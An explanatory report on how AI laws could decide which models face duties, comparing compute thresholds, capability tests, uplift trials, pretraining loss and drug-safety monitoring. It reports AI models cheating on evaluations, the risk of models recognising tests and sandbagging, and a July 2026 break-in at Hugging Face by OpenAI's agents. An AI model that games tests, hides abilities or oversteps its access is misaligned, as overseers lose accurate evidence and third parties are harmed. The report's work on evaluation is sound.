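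OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, and the compute figure is Epoch AI's best guess. The comparison also combines two changes, because o1 had more training and used more compute on each answer. It still illustrates the weakness of a simple total. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a model and another tenth of that to train it to reason, the total would be 8.8 × 10^25, which is below the state threshold despite a large gain in ability.

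A second example, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, avoids some of this uncertainty because it follows a single model through training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition when reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps. This stage used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

Better algorithms weaken the link further. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, research has found that they contribute as much as a doubling of training compute every nine months. The compute needed for a given level of performance therefore halves every nine months and falls to a sixteenth after three years. If that rate has held since President Biden's executive order of October 2023, a model that would then have needed 10^26 operations now needs about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU threshold.

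On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some used considerably less compute than that. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, McCandlish said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms and not only from more compute. AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces those algorithms, so McCandlish expects that progress could speed up without much larger training runs.

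According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. Anthropic therefore didn't get below 10^26 by leaving those stages out. But "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Nesov also speculated that Anthropic had partly distilled one of the smaller models from a larger one. If so, the smaller model's total omits some of the compute behind its abilities.

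The disclosure is strong evidence that a threshold of 10^26 misses capable models, but much weaker evidence that the most capable models need little compute, since the company's largest may be among the exceptions. The legal effect also depends on how a law assigns its duties. In California, a company that has trained one model above 10^26 is a frontier developer, however much compute it used for its other models. But its models below the threshold are not "frontier models" under the Act, so duties that apply to each frontier model separately don't cover them.

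Anthropic had hinted at this earlier, in a note that Willison (2025) reproduced in March 2025. The company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. Nearly two years later, most of its new releases were still below the threshold. Outsiders could hardly have noticed, because the leading companies usually keep their training compute secret from competitors. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information had a commercial cost. A regulator with legal powers may find training compute easy to audit, but the public has had to rely on estimates.

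These lower figures also affect proposals for international AI agreements, several of which would have inspectors monitor the large computing clusters that developers need for frontier models. backslashN argued that if such models need less compute than people thought, a country or company could train one on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, a figure the disclosure doesn't include.

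Training compute also reflects little of what people do with a model once they have it. Claude Code, for example, makes Anthropic's models much more useful for programming by giving them access to files and other tools, without any further training. Epoch AI likewise found that OpenAI's o3 performed significantly better with tools. A regulator that relied on compute would treat a model the same with or without them.

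### A filter before closer scrutiny

Most supporters of compute thresholds accept that compute is a poor measure of danger and want to use it as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler propose that developers of models above the threshold notify the government, test their models and assess the risks. The test results, not the compute figure, would then determine which safeguards the developer needs. Regulators could require some precautions from the start, provided developers could drop any that proved unnecessary.

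The Commission takes a similar view. Its guidelines use another compute figure, 10^23, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission called compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable one for now. The developer's right to rebut the presumption at 10^25 also fits the use of compute as a first filter.

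On this view, missed alarms matter more than false ones. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold has to do some tests and paperwork, and the tests can then clear the model. But a model that never reaches the second stage may never get a closer look. The examples of o1, R1-Zero and Claude therefore damage the filter defence more than a long list of harmless models above the threshold would. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left one serious case outside regulation, the break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026.

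A lower threshold would catch more of these models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. But it would not help with a model whose abilities come mainly from compute the law doesn't count. Developers can shift their spending to uncounted compute for commercial reasons, such as making a model cheaper to run, or to avoid a threshold on purpose. Only the EU could still cover such a model without new legislation, because it can designate individual models.

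Epoch AI criticizes compute thresholds but expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing first in the models that use the most compute. If so, a threshold can alert regulators to the first model with a new dangerous ability. It works less well for later models, because other developers learn to reproduce the ability with fewer operations. A compute threshold therefore suits a drafter who mainly wants early notice of new dangers better than one who wants to cover every dangerous model on the market.

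Heim and Koessler also considered combining compute with the number of users, to catch widely used models, or with capability evaluations, to catch the most capable ones. Another option is "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the algorithms. At the rate of improvement described above, a run of 6 × 10^24 operations today would count as about 10^26 operations with the algorithms of late 2023. Heim and Koessler judged effective compute a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure, because the adjustment depends on each company's own techniques, which it keeps secret. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, but can't check this without access to their figures.

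## Capability tests and pretraining loss as the measure

If training compute only identifies the models that deserve a closer look, another measure is needed to determine which of them are dangerous. The companies' own frameworks use capability evaluations. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers also agree on limits based on pretraining loss, which they already record during training.

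### From a feared event to a pass mark

To design a test for a dangerous capability, a developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, how they would do it and what stops them today. For biological weapons, the person might be a novice who can find instructions but can't carry out the laboratory work. The developer then chooses harmless tasks that require the missing skill and tries to get the AI model's best performance on them, a step called elicitation. The last step is to set a pass mark, the score at which the rule takes effect.

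Testers can easily miss a dangerous capability if they don't try hard enough to elicit it. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends running each test several times with varied prompts and checking whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a refusal to answer. If a law specifies the tasks but not how much effort testers must make, a developer could try each task once with a simple prompt and record a failure.

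The number of attempts matters too. A model that fails a task 30 times out of 30 could still have a true success rate of about 9.5%, because a model with that rate would fail 30 times in a row one time in twenty. At that rate, a malicious user who made another 30 attempts, and could tell when one had worked, would have a 95% chance of succeeding.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

The tests that take the least work can indicate that a model is probably safe, but they can't establish that it is dangerous. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, testers compare a new model with an older one already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, it is probably safe too. If it scores higher, testers know only that it needs closer study.

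A bottleneck assessment tests for one ability that experts believe stands between an attacker and serious harm, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. A model without that ability poses little danger, provided the experts chose the right bottleneck, but a model with it may still be harmless if other obstacles remain. Testers can then run a threat simulation, in which people attempt a long stretch of the harmful process in a safe form, some with the model and some without. The simulation measures how much the model raises their success rate, so it can provide evidence that the model is dangerous or that it is not.

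The wording of a trigger determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. A rule that requires safeguards once "the model has the capability" lets the developer continue without them after an unclear result, while a rule that requires them once "the developer cannot rule the capability out" brings them into force. The second wording causes more false alarms, so it suits safeguards that a developer can later remove. An inexpensive test is enough to trigger those safeguards, but a rule that halts training should rest on something closer to a threat simulation.

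### Benchmarks and composite indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a computer can usually grade. It is quick and easy to repeat, but it stops distinguishing between models once their scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge published in 2020, random guessing scores 25%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Developers have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

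A composite index avoids depending on any one test. Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, on one scale. In a common version of the method,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. With a equal to 1, a model whose capability matches the difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of capability raises that to 73%. A model already four units above the difficulty scores 98.2%, and one more unit adds only 1.1 points. The benchmark is then saturated, and the index has to rely on harder ones. As the research notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, it can do so without testing every model on every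 benchmark.

An index score is an estimate, so a rule that sets a pass mark has to state whether the central estimate or a limit of the confidence interval counts. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a confidence interval from 151.54 to 158.38. If the pass mark were 155, the model would fall short on the central estimate but cross on the upper limit. The rule also has to fix the version of the index, because new benchmarks can change the estimates for old models. Anthropic runs its own version, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

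The bigger drawback for a drafter is that an index measures general ability, while most threat models concern a specific ability. The Frontier Model Forum warns that two models can perform alike on general tests even if one has improved in a narrow area that matters for risk. Two models with the same index score may therefore differ greatly in how much they could help someone make a weapon.

Harder tests are also becoming difficult to supply. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tests public models for abilities that could speed up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that these abilities are getting harder to measure. If a legislature writes a particular test into a statute, models will probably reach its ceiling within a few years. After that, every new model will cross a pass mark set below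 the ceiling, and none will ever cross one set above it. A statute can avoid this by naming the ability and letting an agency choose the test, although this gives the agency more discretion.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures what a model adds to a person's own ability. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

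Both groups worked on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They had goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols, and their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI models. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of those without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

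That interval excludes a tripling of the completion rate but not a doubling. The trial could therefore count as clearing those models for those tasks under a policy that defined dangerous uplift as a threefold increase, but not under one that set the threshold at twofold. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Because far fewer did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

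Smaller outcomes suggest a modest benefit. In the model group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the step. A pooled analysis estimated the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised that analysis afterwards to compensate for the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

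The result may also reflect how novices use models. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells. A trained attacker might get more out of the same model, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though it had no authority over the design.

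*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A regulator that relied on this experiment alone could have concluded that models already gave novices dangerous help, although the laboratory trial detected no significant gain in completing the work.

Even a sound null result goes out of date as models improve. Two of the companies released new models before the laboratory trial had finished, and Hong and colleagues published six months after it ended. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong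 method of assembly. A 2026 model recommended the correct fragments and method. The novices' lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle, and another, the models' wrong advice, has since shrunk. It would take another trial to find out whether novices would now succeed.

An eight-week trial is too slow to serve as the trigger for every new model, and is more useful for checking whether a quicker test predicts what people can do in practice. Shorter trials are possible for some dangers. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

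The pilot covered only one task, but it shows why a rule must name its baseline. Suppose a rule applies when a model makes researchers at least twice as fast as its predecessor did, and each new model brings a 1.8-fold gain. The rule would never apply, even though researchers would be almost six times as fast after three generations. A fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI or a named older model, avoids this problem.

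### Pretraining loss from first principles

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. If it gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. The average loss is 1.03, and the exponential of that, 2.81, is the perplexity. This means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.81 equally likely tokens. Developers measure loss on text held out of the training data, so that the model can't have memorised it.

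A lower loss usually means a better model, but not always. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a model can have lower perplexity and still be less accurate, because perplexity depends on confidence as well as correctness. For example, a model that chooses between two tokens and always gives the right one a probability of 0.51 is right every time and has a loss of 0.67. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.95 nine times out of ten and 0.2 the tenth time is wrong one time in ten, but its loss is only 0.21.

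Loss has practical advantages as a measure. It doesn't saturate at 100% as a test's pass rate can, and a developer can track it throughout pretraining, before there is a finished model to test. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Unlike training compute, it also reflects improvements in algorithms. A developer that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the operations would escape a compute threshold but not a loss threshold.

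### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's internal losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that developers should use perplexity to inform shared safety standards. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI had tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019 and had measured it on the company's own held-out code since GPT-3.5. The loss figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other columns convert them, assuming that OpenAI averaged over tokens and used natural logarithms.

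| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Window in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% |

Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki set no number for the first limit. One possible milestone is a successor to current methods of reading a model's written reasoning. As a trigger provision, the proposal uses loss as the measure and a halt as the consequence, and the halt ends when developers reach the safety research milestone instead of on a date.

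Choosing that number would be hard. Pachocki admits he does not know which capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would emerge at which loss. Any limit on loss would therefore rest on extrapolation, whereas a capability evaluation's pass mark at least refers to a specific ability.

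There may also be little time to agree on one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and since February it has been falling at about 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

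The steeper line is based on less than a year of releases. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges its held-out data set is small. Mowshowitz doubts the objection but thinks it could be right.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve and setting out three drawbacks of loss as a limit. The main one is that it doesn't register what a model learns afterwards, in reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal capability index:

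| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which fits Epoch AI's assumption, when comparing them, that OpenAI built one from the other. A loss cap of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz points out that the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A rule based on loss alone would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

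Kaplan's second objection, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), is that developers could easily change training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite loss as soon as the test text contains one, yet it can still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but subtler ones, such as training on data unlike the test text, could be hard to tell from ordinary design choices. The LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, concedes that deliberate sabotage would be easy but considers loss harder to game than most plausible alternatives. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, considers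 loss very easy to game, because a developer could raise it while barely weakening the abilities the developer cares about.

The third objection concerns incentives. If a rule limits only pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path. Anthropic has thousands of automated environments for that stage, and a faulty one can reward the wrong behaviour. According to 凤凰网, the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another point from Anthropic, that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods and save them to apply as soon as the limit was lifted.

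The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki concedes in the post that loss doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, and proposes combining it with other measurements. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would accept even a limit on loss alone if a reasonable third party administered it. They would add further limits because loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, though they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

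### Comparing one developer's loss with another's

A single limit can't be applied to the losses companies publish, because those losses aren't on the same scale. Each company splits text into tokens with its own software, called a tokenizer. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If the first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the second's splits it into 1,250, its loss per token is 0.72. The second model would appear to have passed the level at which OpenAI's models began producing new mathematics, even though it predicts the passage no better than the first.

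Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would bind Anthropic first. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. OpenAI employees replied that this adjustment would not be difficult.

The test text is a bigger obstacle, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, and some code is easier to predict than other code. Kaplan therefore thinks only the slopes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared, not their levels. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared data set. The third party would have to keep the text secret, since a developer that trained on it would report too low a loss. But a developer trying to keep its loss above a limit would have an incentive to make its model worse at predicting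 that kind of text.

Until such a data set exists, a loss threshold works best within one company. A developer could promise to pause for new safety tests whenever its models' loss on a fixed set of its own text falls by a stated amount, which requires no comparison with other developers.

### Models that recognise a test

All the tests described so far, apart from loss, are accurate only if the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. There is a precedent in cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions while they were running.

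METR checked for strategic underperformance when it evaluated GPT-5 before the model's release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), its researchers used another AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also found many cases of cheating. Cheating inflates a score, so a model can reach the pass mark without the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

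That reassurance may not hold for later models. Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of when they are being tested or trained as their loss falls, and expects the main methods of auditing them to deteriorate further. The METR review relied on the model's written reasoning. If that reasoning stops revealing models' intentions, testers will lose one of their best ways to distinguish a weak model from one that is deliberately underperforming.

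A pass mark can be much less reliable if models recognise the test and underperform. Suppose that, before testing, a model has a 30% chance of having a dangerous capability, and the test detects the capability 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the model scores below the pass mark, the chance that it has the capability drops to about 4%. Now suppose a capable model recognises the test and underperforms half the time. The detection rate halves to 45%, and a model that scores below the pass mark still has about a 19% chance of having the capability.

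Lowering the pass mark would help little, because a model that is hiding an ability can score below any mark. Loss might help more, since developers measure it before the training that shapes how a model behaves in a test. If a model did much worse on capability tests than its developer had forecast from its loss, testers would have a reason to investigate, although faults in the later training could produce the same gap. A trigger provision can also require evidence that the score reflects the model's full ability, such as a review of the model's reasoning and the results of extra training designed to draw out hidden abilities. Without that evidence, a low score should count as inconclusive, and a rule that applies when a developer "cannot rule the capability out" would then require the safeguards.

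## Incident counts and substitute endpoints: the record in pharmaceuticals

Capability tests and pretraining loss help forecast what an AI model might do. An incident count records what has already gone wrong, so a model can't lower it by underperforming on a test. Drug regulators have used reports of harm for decades. They also approve some drugs based on a proxy for the benefit patients want, and later trials have shown how often those proxies fail to predict that benefit.

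### From reports to a signal

A doctor who suspects that a drug has harmed a patient can report it to a national database. The raw number of reports is a poor measure of a drug's safety, because a widely used drug gets more reports than a rarely used one even if it is no more dangerous. Regulators often don't know how many people took each drug, so they compare its reports with those for other drugs. One measure they use, the proportional reporting ratio, is the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction, divided by the same share for all other drugs.

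| | Reports of heart attacks | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 500 | 4% |
| All other drugs | 200 | 50,000 | 0.4% |

Here the ratio is 4% divided by 0.4%, or 10. The usual criteria for a signal, meaning a possible hazard that deserves investigation, are at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than one time in twenty. If there were no connection, about two of the new drug's reports would mention heart attacks, but 20 do, which gives a chi-squared value of about 148.

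These criteria produced 481 signals for 15 newly marketed drugs in the UK's database, so a signal can only be a reason to look more closely.

The ratio can also understate a risk. If publicity about headaches brought in 500 extra reports for the new drug, the share mentioning heart attacks would drop to 2% and the ratio to 5, although just as many patients had heart attacks. A drug that doubled every kind of reaction would have a ratio of 1. The method also depends on doctors suspecting the drug. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* gives an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported, and describes voluntary reporting as poor at detecting events that are common even without the drug, such as heart attacks.

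### RotaShield: a pause after 15 reports

In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe stomach infections in infants. By 7 July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a blockage in which one segment of bowel folds into another. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then recommended postponing further doses until November, and explained its reasons in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*.

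The number of reports was not unusually high. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and counting one week after each dose gives some 29,000 infant-years. Before the vaccine, New York hospitals admitted 51 infants with the condition per 100,000 infant-years. At that rate, about 15 cases would have occurred by chance in the week after a dose, but only 12 of the reported cases had begun in that week. A rule triggered when reports exceeded the expected number would not have taken effect.

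CDC acted because of the timing of the cases and other evidence. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, whereas cases unrelated to the vaccine should have been spread over a longer period. Many cases had probably gone unreported. Trials before licensing had found five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 others, a difference that could have been chance. Two other sources did not depend on doctors volunteering reports. Hospital records at the health provider Kaiser Permanente in northern California showed a rate of 314 per 100,000 infant-years in the week after vaccination, against 45 among unvaccinated infants. A search of hospital cases in Minnesota found a rate of 292 in the week after vaccination.

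Those two rates were based on one case and three cases, respectively, and neither study could rule out chance. But a pause in July carried little risk, because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country and more data would arrive before it began. In October the government's vaccine advisers withdrew their recommendation, and the manufacturer took RotaShield off the market.

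The same evidence might not have justified a pause elsewhere. Rotavirus killed about 20 American children a year but an estimated 600,000 worldwide, so in a poor country a delay of a few months could have led to far more deaths than the vaccine's side effect.

### Why early looks need stricter limits

In a clinical trial, researchers know how many patients received the drug, and an independent monitoring board can examine the results while the trial is running. Each additional check raises the probability of a false alarm. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the board checks at five evenly spaced points for a difference that chance would produce 5% of the time in a single check. The probability that at least one check shows such a difference is about 14%.

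A stopping boundary corrects for this by demanding stronger evidence at each look than a single test would. In a widely used version, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, the demand is greatest at the beginning, when a few deaths can create a large difference that later disappears. With five looks and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the limits are:

| Look | Share of data collected | Difference needed, in standard errors | Chance of so large a difference at that look if the drug has no effect |
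|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4% |

Monitoring boards often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, since continuing a dangerous trial is worse than stopping a harmless one early.

An agency that checks incident figures every month has the same problem. If a safe company has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold in any month, and the months are independent, it has a 46% chance of crossing it at least once in a year. A drafter should therefore set the threshold based on how many false alarms it would cause over a year or more.

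A board that stops a trial without following such a procedure can ruin the evidence. Nissen (2006), in *ADAPT*, argued that nobody could reliably interpret the data on heart risks from a trial of anti-inflammatory drugs for preventing Alzheimer's disease, because researchers had stopped the trial early and without rigorous procedures.

### Vioxx and the closing of the counting window

The VIGOR trial compared the painkiller Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in people with rheumatoid arthritis. Its main purpose was to compare harm to the digestive system, but the researchers also recorded heart attacks. The results published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 left out three heart attacks, all in patients taking Vioxx. In *Expression of Concern*, the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), gave the figures with and without those three.

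| | Vioxx | Naproxen | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks without the three | 17 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Heart attacks with the three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 |

Merck, the maker of Vioxx, replied that the three extra cases occurred after a cut-off date fixed in advance, according to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ. Fixing the date in advance is good practice, because researchers who choose it after seeing the results can pick the date that gives the most favorable result. But a company memorandum showed that at least two of the article's authors knew about the extra cases four and a half months before publication.

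All three patients were in the group with no medical reason to take aspirin. Adding them raised that group's count from 9 to 12, compared with 4 on naproxen, and the ratio from 2.25 to 3. Curfman and colleagues concluded that the omission had misleadingly made the danger look different in people who needed aspirin and people who did not.

The article's interpretation of its results also made the danger easy to overlook. Even without the three omitted cases, patients on Vioxx had heart attacks at more than four times the rate of those on naproxen, but the article presented this as a benefit of naproxen rather than as harm from Vioxx. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after the monitoring board of a separate placebo-controlled trial found a significant increase in heart problems and recommended stopping the trial. More than 80 million people had taken the drug by then.

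An incident rule needs a cut-off date too, or nobody could calculate the count. The rule can still require the company to disclose later incidents next to the official figure, along with the extra period of use they cover. For VIGOR, the company would have disclosed three heart attacks in about 383 further person-years on Vioxx, or 7.8 per thousand person-years, close to the earlier rate of 7.3.

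### Substitute endpoints

Trials that wait for deaths or lasting disability can take years, so regulators sometimes accept a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is supposed to predict how patients will fare. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, stress that a good surrogate must predict how treatment will change the outcome, not just correlate with it. Cholesterol meets that standard, because trials have shown that lowering it reduces heart disease.

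The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested a surrogate endpoint that failed. People who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing those beats with drugs seemed likely to save lives. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers gave patients one of three drugs and kept only those whose irregular beats it suppressed, about three-quarters of them. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or take a placebo.

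After ten months on average, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the three drugs, had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on a placebo (3.0%). The drugs had more than doubled the death rate, even though they had worked on the surrogate in every one of these patients. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. The difference was about 3.9 standard errors, enough to cross the boundary in the table above at the second look, though not at the first. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo. A follow-up trial of the third drug, moricizine, also ended early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* attributes this to an excess of cardiac deaths in the first two weeks and little prospect of showing a long-term benefit.

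AI developers could make the same mistake with safety tests. Models that refuse a larger share of dangerous requests in a test may also cause less harm in use. But if a developer trains a model specifically to refuse the test's questions, the model's score can improve while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same.

### Approving first and confirming later

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used accelerated approval to let companies sell some drugs for serious conditions based on an unproven surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. This resembles a trigger provision that takes effect immediately based on a proxy and requires someone to check the proxy afterwards.

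Three studies give similar figures for what happened next. Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* covers most types of drug. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 166 uses of cancer drugs, and *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers 90.

| Approvals studied | Converted to full approval | Still awaiting confirmation | Withdrawn |
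|---|---|---|---|
| Most drugs, 1992–2025 (Ronnebaum) | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| Cancer drugs, 1992–2022 (*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*) | 61% | 20% | 18% |
| Cancer drugs, 2012–2020 (Naci and colleagues) | 57% | 26% | 18% |

The FDA sometimes converts an approval without evidence that the drug helps people live longer. Of the 51 uses in the last row that it converted, 25 had evidence of longer survival. The confirmatory trials for the other 26 relied on surrogates again.

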